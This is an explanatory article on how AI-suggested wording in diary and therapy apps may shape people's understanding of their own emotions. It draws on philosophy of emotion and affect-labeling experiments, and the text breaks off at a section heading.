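# AI-suggested wording and how people understand their own emotions

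## What happens when an assistant proposes words for a feeling

People use AI writing assistants for emails and essays, but also for private writing such as diaries, conversations about a bad week and exercises from psychotherapy. In private writing, the assistant often suggests words for the writer's own emotions. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction study what happens when writers accept these suggestions.

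Suppose a woman types "I've felt off since Mum's call" in her diary app. The app's assistant suggests another sentence, "I felt guilty for setting a boundary with my mother." She accepts it and closes the app.

Her own sentence gave only a vague state and a time. The sentence she accepted names an emotion and its cause. It also adds an event she had not mentioned, setting a boundary, and describes it in the language of popular therapy. Perhaps she did refuse her mother something on the phone and felt guilty about it. She may equally have been angry, worried by something her mother let slip about her health, or coming down with a cold.

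Such an assistant runs on a language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Given the woman's entry and an instruction to put it more clearly, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the sentence is complete. Writing about difficult calls with mothers presumably often mentions guilt and boundaries, so a sentence about them is a plausible continuation. The model has no information about this call or the woman's feelings beyond what she wrote.

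Some tools draw on more than the current entry. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of language-model tools for tracking and reflecting on one's emotions. In 27, the tool used only text. Others also took in speech, photographs, facial expressions, heart rate, or a phone's record of steps and screen time. The software mostly turned these into text or labels before the model processed them. A racing heart after a phone call narrows the possible feelings a little, but it fits both anger and guilt.

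### Forms of help, from a question to a rewrite

Assistants differ in how much of the wording they supply. Applied to the woman's entry, five forms of help might look like this, from the least wording to the most:

| Form of help | What she might see | What she still does |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What has been on your mind since the call?" | Writes the whole answer |
| List of emotion words | Guilty, angry, sad, worried, drained | Picks a word and writes everything around it |
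| Restatement | "It sounds as if you feel guilty about something you told her." | Agrees, corrects or ignores it; her entry stays as it was |
| Inline completion | After "since Mum's call", in grey: "because I feel guilty about saying no" | Presses a key, or types her own ending |
| Full rewrite | "I felt guilty for setting a boundary with my mother." | Approves, edits or rejects the new version |

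Here, a suggestion is wording about the user that an AI system offers and that she may accept, edit or ignore. She accepts a suggestion when she puts it in her text, whether or not she believes it yet. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes scaffolding, where the AI asks questions or offers topics and the writer finds the words, from co-writing, where the AI supplies words or sentences for the text itself. Open questions are scaffolding, while inline completions and rewrites are co-writing. Lists and restatements fall between the two because they give her a word for the feeling but leave her to write the sentence.

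Open questions are common in diary apps. Google's *9 ways AI makes Pixel 10 our most helpful phone yet* describes Pixel Journal, a diary app in which an AI model on the phone produces writing prompts to help the user process her thoughts. Bui and colleagues built an assistant that asks questions during gratitude writing, in which people write about what or whom they are thankful for. It asked a question when the writer requested one or had typed nothing for 20 seconds. A question can carry an assumption even though it adds no text to the entry. For example, the assistant asked how a friendship had influenced or enhanced the writer's experience of her hobby, which assumes that it had.

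An app can suggest emotion words without a language model. Apple's *Journal for your wellbeing on iPhone* describes a diary app in which the user drags a slider to show how she feels, taps any words that describe the feeling, and then taps words for whatever is affecting her most. The woman could ignore the list and keep her own word, "off". If she uses the list, she chooses among words that someone else selected, and the closest one may not be the word she would have chosen on her own.

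Restatements appear mostly in chatbots and therapy tools, where the user describes her day and the program answers. The philosopher Lucy Osler gives an example in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025): someone tells a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work, and it replies that she was brave to have it. She might not have judged her own conduct that way without the reply. Osler contrasts this with a paper diary, which also helps people form their thoughts as they write but doesn't reply. Diary apps have begun to respond to entries. Pixel Journal generates "reflections" on an entry, and, according to Android Authority, its Mood ID feature picks an emoji to match the entry's tone and feelings so that the user can track her moods over time. Augmentiary, a tool included in the review by Liu and colleagues, adds interpretive comments to a diary entry and links it to earlier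 ones.

Most people have probably seen inline completion on a phone keyboard. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* says that users can complete whole sentences with a few taps, using predictions based on their past conversations, writing style and websites they have visited. The co-writing tool of Bui and colleagues offered completions inside a gratitude letter. When a participant had typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", the tool proposed thanks for always being there, and pressing Tab inserted the phrase. Completions appeared after about one second without typing, so a writer who paused to look for a word had very little time to find it before a suggestion appeared. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with autocomplete, classes such tools as active co-writing assistants and cites earlier research in which AI assistants nudged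 people to write about themselves from different perspectives.

Full rewrites vary in how much they change. *Pixel Journal update brings Auto format, Sleep data, and more* (Li, 2026) describes an August 2026 update that lets the user format a whole diary entry automatically in a "simple" or an "expressive" mode. Apple advertises an assistant that drafts text from scratch, or comments on what the user has written, almost anywhere she can type. Therapy tools go further and change the meaning on purpose. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique that replaces a harsh reading of an event with a more balanced one. They instructed GPT-4o to identify the thoughts, emotions and distortions in a person's account of a stressful experience, challenge the unhelpful thinking, and retell the account more constructively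 in the person's own style. A writer who calls herself a complete failure for missing a deadline might read back that she has had a setback and a chance to learn.

With the most automated tools, the user doesn't have to write anything. AutoJournaling, one tool in the review by Liu and colleagues, takes a continuous stream of screenshots from the user's phone, summarises it as a journal and infers the user's feelings from it.

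The length of a suggestion is an imperfect guide to how much interpretation it adds. A rewrite that only corrects the punctuation of "I've felt off since Mum's call" leaves the feeling as vague as it was, while the one-word restatement "Guilty?" names a specific emotion and hints that the person did something wrong. Researchers comparing forms of help therefore need to record what a suggestion added as well as how long it was.

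### How many people use AI for emotional support

About one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Four times as many used them to search for information. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use for emotional support at 20% among people aged 18 to 29 and 2% among those 65 and over. RAND Corporation research reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from chatbots, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

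British figures look higher, partly because the surveys covered more kinds of use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. It counted companionship and social interaction along with support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but only among regular users of language models, and its figure covers talking through problems and asking for help with decisions.

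None of these numbers measures how often people adopt an AI's wording for their own feelings. Many people who ask a chatbot for advice never copy a sentence from it. The woman with the diary might truthfully tell a pollster that she does not use chatbots for emotional support, because she only accepted a line suggested by a diary app.

### What may change, and what may not

When she accepts the suggestion, at least four things could change.

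- The text changes. Her diary has "guilty" where it had "off". Anyone can establish this by comparing the two drafts.
- Her belief about the feeling changes. That evening her sister asks what is wrong, and she answers, sincerely, that she feels guilty about the call. To learn this, a researcher has to ask her, and preferably without showing her the sentence again.
- The feeling changes. Her unease might lift once it has a name, or harden into a guilt that was not there before. Studies usually rely on people's ratings of their emotions before and after.
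- Her lasting story about herself changes. A year later she describes herself as someone who feels guilty whenever she stands up to her mother. Only a study that goes back to people after weeks or months can pick this up.

Any of these can happen without the others. She may accept the sentence without believing it, because it reads well and she is tired. She may delete it and still lie awake wondering whether what she felt was guilt. A kinder account of her day might cheer her up even if she thinks it slightly false. Yang and colleagues designed their study to allow for these differences. Their 28 participants rated their emotions after writing and again after reading the AI's version, and answered separate questions about authenticity (whether the text fitted who they were or what they felt) and ownership (whether it felt like their own). The study took a single session of about an hour,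 so it could not track how participants' stories about themselves changed over time.

Suggested wording in a diary can also shape a person's story about herself later, even if she didn't believe it on the day she wrote the entry. Osler draws on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who argues that people spread their autobiographical memory over photographs, souvenirs, diaries and other people, and build their stories about themselves partly from what these help them recall. If the woman rereads her entry after her memory of the call has faded, the line about guilt may be most of what she has to go on, and she may not remember that the assistant wrote it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, raises a similar possibility, that people take generated content into their stories about themselves until the boundary between their own expression and the system's blurs.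 The argument from memory shows only how this could happen with diaries, and finding out how often it does would take empirical research.

Osler distinguishes three things that people ordinarily lump together as "knowing yourself". Self-knowledge is, broadly, factual information about oneself, such as the woman's knowledge that her mother rang on Sunday and that she has slept badly since. Self-understanding is how a person interprets that information, her actions and her sense of who she is. The woman reaches a self-understanding when she puts the bad nights down to guilt about having said no. A self-narrative is the story a person constructs about who she is and who she is becoming. The woman has one if she comes to see herself as a dutiful daughter who is learning to refuse. Osler stresses that the three affect one another, since a story rests on facts and interpretations and then influences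 which facts a person notices. Someone who sees herself as a dutiful daughter will probably notice guilt sooner than irritation after the next call.

The accepted sentence involves all three. It states as fact that she set a boundary, interprets her unease as guilt, and fits her into a familiar story about adult children and their parents. The interpretation matters most here, because she can check the fact better than anyone else can, and one diary entry seldom makes a life story. If she habitually treats the assistant's interpretations as settled, she moves towards what the philosopher Eleanor Byrne calls narrative deference, which is letting another party decide how an important part of one's own story is told.

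The central question is whether accepting AI wording about a feeling changes only the text, or also what the writer believes about the feeling and what she feels. The difference hardly matters in a work email, where the goal is to produce the text, but it matters more in a diary or therapy exercise, where the text is mainly a means of helping the writer. Yang and colleagues distinguish modifying a person's self-presentation from possibly reshaping her self-understanding.

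A change in what people write doesn't show that their beliefs about their feelings have changed. If people with an assistant wrote "guilty" twice as often as people without one, some of them might have come to believe they felt guilty. Others might have accepted the word because it was close enough, or because they already thought they felt guilty. A better experiment would randomly suggest "guilty" to some writers and "angry" to others, regardless of what they had written, then ask all of them a day later, in a different setting, how they had felt. If their answers followed the suggestions, the suggestions would have changed what they believed they had felt.

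Even that result would not show whether the writers now understood themselves better or worse. A suggestion can help a person notice something true that she had been avoiding. Whether the woman discovered her guilt or talked herself into it depends on whether, when she typed "off", she had a definite feeling she had not yet named or one that more than one description could have fitted.

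## How describing an emotion could change it

Philosophers and psychologists have given three main accounts of what a person does when she says what she feels. She may be reporting a state that is already there, as she might report a headache. She may be completing an unfinished state, which becomes definite as she finds words for it. Or her words may change the state into a different one. On the first account, the woman who typed "I've felt off since Mum's call" and accepted "I felt guilty for setting a boundary with my mother" felt guilty all along. On the second, her unease became guilt when she put it that way. On the third, her unease was never guilt, and any guilt she feels now began with the sentence.

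### Reporting a feeling that is already there

On the reporting account, the woman had a definite feeling before the assistant suggested any wording. If the feeling was guilt, "guilty" describes it well, and better than "off" did. If she was angry, the sentence she accepted is false because it doesn't match what she felt.

This doesn't require that people always know their own feelings. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran observes that a person can usually say what she believes or feels without watching her own behaviour or consulting other evidence. He adds that this direct knowledge can be wrong, and that an observer might judge some states of mind better. The woman's sister, for example, might hear anger in her voice before the woman notices it herself. Moran also points out that people struggle to work out what they feel, which would make little sense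 if whatever they concluded automatically came true.

Some researchers hold that language has little effect on emotions. In their review and proposal *Enlanguaged emotions*, Dreon and Foolen (2026) count the psychologist Paul Ekman among them because he regards certain emotions as innate. They also quote the linguists Wharton and de Saussure, who report that Tahitian has no word for fear but argue that this makes little or no difference to the emotional lives of people in Tahiti.

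### Completing an unfinished feeling

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in *The Principles of Art* (1938), described a man who notices some disturbance in himself but can only say, "I feel ... I don't know what I feel." He is helpless and oppressed until he expresses the emotion, usually by speaking. Then the oppression lifts, although the emotion stays. If he puts anger into hot and bitter words, he is still angry, but now he knows it. Collingwood called this an exploration because the man doesn't know what the emotion is until he has expressed it, so he can't choose his words as the means to a goal he has already set.

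Collingwood distinguished expressing an emotion from describing it. Saying "I am angry" describes the feeling by putting it in a class with every other anger. Expressing it brings out what is peculiar to this anger, with this person, for this cause, and a good curse can do that without mentioning anger. By that standard, the sentence about guilt and boundaries is mostly description. A line about what her mother said, and how long neither of them spoke afterwards, might express more. Collingwood thought that a ready-made vocabulary of emotions could only make a poet's language worse. A language model's most likely continuation has a similar weakness, because it reflects what many people have written about many calls.

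Even so, he did not think people had to find all the words themselves. He argued that a reader who understands a poem expresses her own emotions in the poet's words, which become hers too. She can do this only if she is capable of the emotion. The sentence the woman accepted could therefore express what she feels, if she recognises her feeling in it, but she will find little to recognise in a sentence that would suit thousands of other daughters.

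Robert Hopkins's *Imaginative Understanding, Affective Profiles, and the Expression of Emotion in Art* (2017) develops Collingwood's view in a way that suggests what would make "guilty" fit a vague feeling of being "off". Hopkins notes that the raw feeling at a given moment may be the same whether someone is anxious, irritated or has drunk too much coffee. The difference lies in how the feeling would change if other things changed, which he calls its affective profile. Fear grows as the threat comes closer and shrinks as the person gains confidence. Frustration peaks when what the person wants is just out of reach.

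The woman's unease also has a profile. Guilt would probably ease if her mother rang to say that she hadn't minded. Anger might not, and the effects of coffee would wear off by evening whatever her mother said. If her unease already behaved like guilt, calling it guilt described what she already felt. But if it would have responded partly like guilt and partly like anger, choosing that word could have settled which emotion it became.

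In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that emotion words partly shape the feelings they describe, rather than only marking feelings that would exist without them. He observes that people who acquire a more sophisticated vocabulary often come to have more sophisticated emotions as well as better descriptions of them. A powerful novel can show a reader an emotion she had not been aware of, and no one can then neatly separate her new ability to identify it from a new ability to feel it. But Taylor also holds that believing a description does not make it true. People cannot force just any description on themselves, and others may judge that one they gladly adopted is inauthentic or wrong. He concludes that a human being is a "self-interpreting animal", whose understanding of her experience is part of the experience itself.

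This changes what counts as a mistake about oneself, which for Taylor is partly a failure to match the facts and partly a kind of bad faith or repression. If the woman adopts the word "guilty" because she finds it easier to be guilty than to be angry with her mother, she has made this kind of mistake even if she goes on to feel guilty.

*What language does to feelings* (Colombetti, 2009) separates several effects that "completing" a feeling can cover. Colombetti argues that language sometimes only reports a feeling, but can also clarify, enhance or help to constitute it, and can induce new and surprising feelings. The suggested sentence might clarify the woman's unease by directing her to the moment in the call when it began, or it might make the unease stronger. It might also induce a feeling she didn't have before, such as embarrassment at seeing the word "boundary" in her own diary. Colombetti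 adds that labels make complex feelings visible and easy to access, which is convenient but gives the label an advantage over whatever it left out. Next month the woman will find "guilty" in her diary much more easily than she will recall what "off" was like.

### Changing a feeling by stating it

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people often use words to do things. Someone who says "I promise to ring on Friday" is making a promise rather than describing one. In *Against constructionism*, the historian William Reddy (1997) introduced the term "emotives" for statements about one's own emotions, which in his view fit neither Austin's descriptions nor his performances such as promising. "I feel guilty" refers to a state, as a description does, but saying it also alters that state. It may intensify the guilt, weaken it, or make the speaker realise that she doesn't feel guilty, and she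 doesn't control which. The encyclopedia entry *Emotive (sociology)* stresses that individuals help shape their emotions by trying to express them, alongside the expectations of their society.

If Reddy is right, the woman learns little by asking only whether her sentence accurately described how she felt in the hours after the call. She also has to see how the sentence affects her. Her unease then may not have been guilt, even though she feels guilty now. The sentence can also fail to do what she wanted, as when she writes "guilty" to be done with the matter and then spends the evening composing apologies. If she only pressed a key to accept the sentence, it is less clear that she made an emotional statement. Reddy's theory concerns people who try to say what they feel, and approving a sentence on a screen can take much less effort.

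### Emotions built with concepts

In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, words matter earlier, while the emotion is still forming. Researchers in this tradition, whom Dreon and Foolen quote, hold that bodily sensations are often ambiguous. The brain interprets them in a given situation using concepts, which people learn partly through words, and the person then experiences fear, anger or guilt. The woman may have had an unpleasant, restless state that was not yet any particular emotion. The word "guilty" gives her a concept for it, and what she feels from then on may be guilt. She would be mistaken if that concept made poor sense of her bodily sensations and her situation, since the theory does not treat guilt as a fixed inner state that exists before it is named.

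Ekman is a main opponent of the view that concepts help create emotions. He holds that emotions such as fear and anger are innate, so a person can have one without a concept of it, and the word only names the result. Barrett replies that evidence from linguistics, anthropology and psychology does not support anger, sadness, fear, disgust and happiness as robust universal categories. Dreon and Foolen report that Van Heijst and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025, which distinguishes an emotion, a bodily response that promotes survival, from a feeling, the person's interpretation of the bodily changes. Words could then change the feeling without changing the emotion. Barrett and her colleagues reject this distinction.

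The two sides disagree most about emotions that people may share with infants and other animals. Guilt about refusing one's mother differs because it involves a view of what a daughter owes. A baby needs no such view to be startled by a loud voice. Someone who agrees with Ekman about fear can therefore still accept that concepts help form the woman's guilt.

### The argument that interpretation partly makes the feeling

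Taylor's view supports an argument that accepting a suggestion changes more than the text:

1. Some feelings depend partly on how the person who has them interprets them.
2. When she accepts a phrasing, it becomes her interpretation.
3. So, where her feeling is of this kind, accepting a phrasing changes the feeling as well as the report.

Moran distinguishes several meanings of Premise 1. In the strongest, believing that one has a feeling is enough to have it. Moran thinks this holds only for a few states, such as ambivalence and mistrust. Someone who believes she has mixed feelings has at least some doubt, which is all that mixed feelings require. Believing that one is wholehearted is not enough to make it true, because being wholehearted means having no doubts. If an assistant suggests "I have mixed feelings about my mother" and the user believes it, the sentence is therefore likely to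 become at least slightly true, though the ambivalence may be no more than a passing thought.

In a more modest sense, a person's interpretation is part of her overall state even when it is false. Moran imagines two people who are grateful to a benefactor. One sees his gratitude as simple, while the other, more cynical, thinks his is full of resentment. They will feel, think and act differently towards the benefactor, yet the cynic may be wrong about himself. In this sense, premise 1 is nearly certain but the conclusion is weak, because the woman's overall state would include the belief that she feels guilty even if she didn't feel guilty.

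The argument is most interesting if premise 1 means that a new belief about a feeling causes the person to feel something different. This is more plausible for some feelings than for others.

Physical pain gives little support to the idea that describing a feeling can change it. Moran contrasts emotions with pain, which responds much less to what people believe about it. In general, people can have a bodily condition without having the right concept for it, so someone who cannot tell heartburn from a heart murmur can still have either.

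Fear usually changes when a person's beliefs about the danger change. If the woman was afraid that her mother was ill, a clear test result would probably bring relief. Calling the fear "anxiety" would not change whether her mother was ill. Her beliefs about the danger matter more than her beliefs about the fear itself, but even their effect is limited, since people with phobias often know that they are in no danger and remain afraid.

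Guilt fits premise 1 much better, because it includes the thought of having done wrong. Moran quotes a 1981 passage in which Taylor argues that when he comes to see his guilt as false, the emotion itself is different. Moran agrees that the person now feels something else, perhaps relief mixed with embarrassment. But this new emotion has replaced the old one, and the later understanding doesn't alter what he felt before. In the same way, the woman's sentence could make her feel guilty tonight without making it true that she felt guilty on Sunday.

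The word "guilty" in her sentence also implies that she did something wrong, even though "setting a boundary" implies that her refusal was healthy. If she believed the whole sentence, her guilt might begin to fade.

Resentment, like guilt, involves a judgement, but the judgement is that somebody else has done wrong. Suppose the assistant had suggested "I resented Mum for asking again." A woman who believed it would have a complaint against her mother, which could turn mild irritation into resentment. She could also be resentful without using the word, holding the same complaint for years while sincerely denying that she resents anyone.

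Grief is harder to assess because, as Matthew Ratcliffe (2017) points out in *Grief and the Unity of Emotion*, it can have many different ingredients, changes markedly over time and has gaps. A widower who enjoys a dinner with friends might see the evening as a pause in his grief or as a sign that he is forgetting his wife. His interpretation could well affect how he feels on the way home. But no description removes the loss, and a sentence an AI suggests that evening covers only a small part of what he is going through.

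### From accepting a sentence to believing it

Premise 2 is false as it stands, because a new description of an emotion is, as Moran writes, "powerless to alter it unless I believe the description." Describing and interpreting, Moran notes, are actions, which people perform for all sorts of reasons. Someone can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt for an exercise without changing her mind about who painted it, but she cannot believe on request that Rembrandt did, because belief depends on what she takes to be true.

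Pressing Tab is this kind of action. The woman may have pressed it for reasons unrelated to whether she felt guilty, such as tiredness or the sentence's good style.

Acceptance may still lead to belief. She might check the assistant's sentence against her memory of the call and decide that it is right. She might come to believe it when she rereads the entry months later. Self-perception theory holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their behaviour, so she might also treat her own entry as evidence about herself.

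The argument therefore needs a weaker second premise, that accepting a phrasing sometimes leads a person to believe it. With that change, the argument shows that accepted wording can alter a feeling such as guilt. Experiments are still needed to find out how often this happens.

### Discovering a feeling and making up one's mind

Moran's main contribution is to explain how a belief about a feeling could change the feeling without the words having any special power. He begins with intentions. A person who wonders what she will wear tomorrow normally hasn't formed an intention yet, so she ends her uncertainty by deciding rather than by detecting an intention.

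"I don't know how I feel about that" can express two kinds of uncertainty. A man might notice that he is self-conscious around a certain woman and jealous when she talks to other people, and try to discover what he feels. Someone else might have conflicting reactions to some news and wonder what to feel about it. That person has no settled feeling to discover until they make up their mind.

The woman with the diary could be doing either. If she wants to know what has kept her awake, she needs evidence about herself, such as what she was thinking about at three in the morning. If she wants to work out how to feel about having refused her mother, she has to think about what her mother asked for on the call, whether she had promised it, and how she said no. Moran borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. When asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, a person considers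 the state of the world rather than searching her mind for a belief. Moran thinks people can often approach their emotions in a similar way, by asking whether there is anything to fear or resent. With emotions, however, people may fail to meet this ideal, because someone can stay afraid after concluding that nothing threatens her.

On this view, interpreting a feeling helps form it when the interpretation is part of deciding how to respond to the situation. If the woman thinks about the call and concludes that she was unkind, her guilt has a basis, and she could explain it to her sister. If she just accepts a suggested wording, it can look as though she has done this thinking when she hasn't. Any guilt that follows has little basis, and it might go away if her sister asked what exactly she did wrong.

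### What an experiment could find

Under all the accounts, some writers in the experiment imagined earlier, with random suggestions of "guilty" or "angry", would repeat the word they had accepted. Other measurements are therefore needed to tell the accounts apart. Researchers could ask the writers, before and after the suggestion, whether they wanted to apologise or complain, and how they would feel if the other person rang to say everything was fine. The answers would give a rough affective profile, in Hopkins's sense, without using the words "guilty" or "angry".

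| If this account is right | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Suggestions change the word that some writers use, but not what they want to do. Writers accept the word that fits their earlier answers more often than the other. |
| Completing | Writers whose earlier answers were vague or mixed move towards the suggested emotion. Writers with a clear pattern barely move. |
| Acting | Writing or saying the sentence has more effect than reading it. Some writers come to feel guiltier and others less guilty, so the average may hide both changes. |
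| Constructed emotion | Having the word in mind while the feeling forms changes the feeling, even in writers who never accept a suggestion. |

If people who had been clearly angry shifted towards guilt, that would count against the simplest version of the reporting account. They might still have been right about their anger, since a new belief may have replaced one definite emotion with another, as Moran describes. A larger effect among writers who had been vague about their feelings would be better evidence for completion. Asking writers about their feelings first might lead them to decide what they feel, so some would need to receive suggestions without the earlier questions.

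Experiments on affect labeling test whether putting a feeling into words makes it weaker or stronger. A change in strength alone would not show which account is correct, because naming the woman's guilt could weaken it whether she had felt it since Sunday or only since she read the sentence.

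## What naming a feeling does to the feeling

In many affect labeling experiments, people who named an unpleasant emotion then reacted less strongly on at least one measure. In others, naming made no difference or made people feel worse. Hardly any of these experiments involved AI, but in many of them participants chose from words that the experimenter had put on the screen, much as people choose from a writing assistant's suggestions.

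### The standard experiment

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The participant looks at an unpleasant picture for a few seconds, such as a frightened face or a photograph of an injury.
2. While she looks, or just afterwards, she names an emotion. On other trials she does a comparison task without emotion words, or only looks.
3. The researchers record her reaction. They may ask her to rate her distress, measure skin conductance (which rises as her hands sweat), or record her brain activity.
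4. She repeats this with dozens of pictures, and the researchers compare the averages.

Researchers have called it affect labeling when participants name their own feeling ("I feel angry"), someone else's ("That person looks angry") or a thing in a picture ("That is blood"). Only the first is a self-description.

Many later studies build on *Putting Feelings Into Words* (Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2007). Thirty people in a brain scanner saw a face above two words, such as "scared" and "angry", and had five seconds to press a button for the word that fitted the face. In other blocks they chose the first name that suited the person's gender, picked a second face that matched the first, or only looked. Choosing a first name is the closest comparison to choosing an emotion word, because participants again saw one face and chose between two words, but neither word was about emotion.

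The amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats and other emotional sights, was less active when participants chose emotion words than when they chose names. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations (d = 0.79), and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Only the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back responses, was more active. Participants with larger increases there tended to have larger decreases in the amygdala (r = −0.51). Lieberman and colleagues proposed that naming an emotion activates this region, which then reduces activity in the amygdala through a third area, the medial prefrontal cortex. The correlation, across 30 people, is consistent with that proposal but cannot establish which region affected the other.

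Unlike the woman who accepted "guilty" in her diary, the people in the scanner were naming a stranger's expression, and one of the two words they chose between was correct. The researchers measured brain activity but didn't ask how anyone felt. Lieberman and three other researchers asked participants about their feelings in *Subjective responses to emotional stimuli during labeling, reappraisal, and distraction* (2011). In the first of their four studies, participants reported less distress while labeling negative pictures than while only watching them. Further studies added distraction and reappraisal, which means reinterpreting a picture so that it is less upsetting, and labeling lowered distress about as much as either.

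Few people expect this. Almost everyone Lieberman's team asked thought picking a negative word would make a disturbing picture feel worse, he recalls in the Association for Psychological Science press release *‘That Giant Tarantula Is Terrifying, but I’ll Touch It’*.

### Naming fear in front of a spider

In *Feelings into words* (2012), Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske tested labeling on a fear that people already had. They asked 88 people who were afraid of spiders to walk up to a live tarantula in an open container. They then divided the participants into four groups, each of 22 people according to HealthDay's *Describing Fear May Regulate Emotional Aspects of Fear*, and sat them in front of another tarantula. One group named their feelings and described the spider, in sentences such as "I'm anxious and frightened by the ugly, terrifying spider." The reappraisal group said calmer things,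 such as that the little spider couldn't hurt them. A third group talked about something irrelevant, and the fourth said nothing. A week later, everyone approached a different tarantula in another place.

The people who had named their fear now sweated less than those in any other group. They also came somewhat closer to the spider than the distraction group, though this difference was only marginally significant. But they reported as much fear as everyone else. According to the press release, the labeling group did far better than the other three, but the paper's abstract supports this only for sweating.

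Participants who used more fear and anxiety words improved more. But participants chose how many of these words to use, so those who used more may also have been the most willing to face the spider.

Whether naming weakened these participants' fear depends on which part of fear one measures. An app that read skin conductance from a watch would have recorded a benefit, but a diary app that asked them to rate their anxiety would have recorded none. Of the two measures, the ratings are more like what people write in a diary.

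In another study with a week's delay, *The lasting effect of words on feelings* (2008), participants did not have to produce any words. Tabibnia, Lieberman and Craske showed them disturbing pictures with or without single-word labels, then showed the same pictures without labels a week later. Lieberman and colleagues, describing an early version of this work, report that bodily reactions at the second viewing were smaller for threatening pictures that had first appeared with negative words.

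### Why naming might calm people

In a 2018 review, Torre and Lieberman called affect labeling, or naming a feeling, a form of implicit emotion regulation. In explicit regulation, a person tries to change how she feels, for instance through reappraisal, such as telling herself that a spider is harmless. In implicit regulation, the feeling changes although she is only trying to describe it. They based their argument on findings that labeling and reappraisal have similar effects on reported feelings, bodily reactions, brain activity and behaviour. *How Putting Feelings into Words Reduces Our Emotional Experiences*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the same argument but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

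The route through the prefrontal cortex is one possible explanation of how naming a feeling affects it. In *Abstract Words as Emotion Buffers*, Walsh and Holmes propose another, that abstract words such as "danger" create some distance from what is upsetting. Under their proposal, a concrete word such as "blood" could do the opposite by bringing the sight back to mind.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Fan and colleagues (2019) tracked the emotional tone of Twitter users' posts and found that negative feeling declined rapidly after a user explicitly named an emotion. But people may well post "I feel awful" when they feel at their worst, and a feeling at its peak will probably subside whether or not they name it.

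Whether suggested wording calms a person may depend on why naming a feeling helps. If it helps because she examines her own state and finds words for it, pressing Tab to accept a ready-made sentence should do little. If reading or choosing almost any emotion word is enough, a suggestion should calm her about as well as her own word would, and a wrong suggestion might calm her too.

### When naming does nothing or makes feelings stronger

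In *Affect labeling*, Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) showed participants unpleasant photographs and asked them to choose which of two labels better described their own feelings. Participants then rated their distress from 1 to 9 and the label's accuracy from 1 to 5. On control trials, they saw the same pictures without labels and chose a coloured frame instead.

In the first experiment, 63 people viewed 60 very unpleasant pictures. Choosing a label lowered their distress, whether they chose it while looking at the picture, immediately afterwards or ten seconds later. In the second, 79 people saw both intense and mild pictures. Choosing a label again lowered distress at the intense pictures but raised it at the mild ones. Both changes were small, less than a third of a standard deviation, and participants thought the labels were accurate for both kinds of picture.

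Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory suggest that a strong emotion word brings related negative thoughts to mind. Those thoughts match what someone already feels when she sees a terrible injury, but they are more negative than what she feels when she sees a mildly unpleasant picture. The woman's feeling of being "off" is closer to the reaction to a mild picture. If their explanation also applies to diaries, the word "guilty" could add to a vague unease that might otherwise have faded by bedtime.

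Herbert, Sfärlea and Blumenthal (2013), in *Your emotion or mine*, came closer than most researchers to supplying people with words for their own feelings. Before each emotional face, participants read a phrase such as "my fear" or "his fear". The phrase always matched the expression on the face, and the researchers did not ask whether participants felt the emotion it named. They recorded the late positive potential, an electrical brain response detected at the scalp from about 0.4 seconds after a picture appears. It is usually larger for emotional pictures.

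In the first experiment, 21 people only read the phrases and looked at the faces. Their late positive potentials were smaller than when meaningless letters came before the faces, and their ratings of how arousing the faces were hardly changed. In the second, the researchers told 17 other people to use phrases like "my fear" to get in touch with their feelings. Their late positive potentials were larger than during passive viewing, and they rated the faces as more arousing. Their ratings of fearful faces averaged 6.02 out of 9 after "my fear" and 5.34 without a phrase.

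The instruction invited people to feel more, so the result does not show that labeling one's own emotion generally makes it stronger. Participants reported repeating the phrases to experience the faces more intensely, for instance by connecting them with events from their own lives. But diary apps and therapists also encourage people to get in touch with their feelings, so the second experiment may be closer to diary writing than an experiment in which people only glance at a label.

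Liang and Lin (2023), in *Current and lasting effects of affect labeling on late positive potential*, found that labeling pictures changed people's brain responses in ways their ratings did not match. The 32 participants labeled pictures as "negative" or "neutral", matched them with other pictures of similar emotional tone, or only viewed them. They rated negative pictures as equally unpleasant after labeling and viewing (3.23 and 3.22 on a scale where 1 is very unpleasant), and slightly more unpleasant after matching (3.00). The late part of the brain response was larger while people labeled negative pictures than while they viewed or matched them. When the same pictures came back moments later, the response was smaller for those that people had labeled. Later in the session, it was still smaller for labeled pictures than for pictures they had only viewed, but the ratings no longer differed.

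Liang and Lin interpret their results to mean that labeling may take more attention at first and leave a weaker reaction afterwards. Someone rating the pictures would not have noticed either change. The participants were sorting photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about naming one's own feelings.

### Naming a feeling before trying to change it

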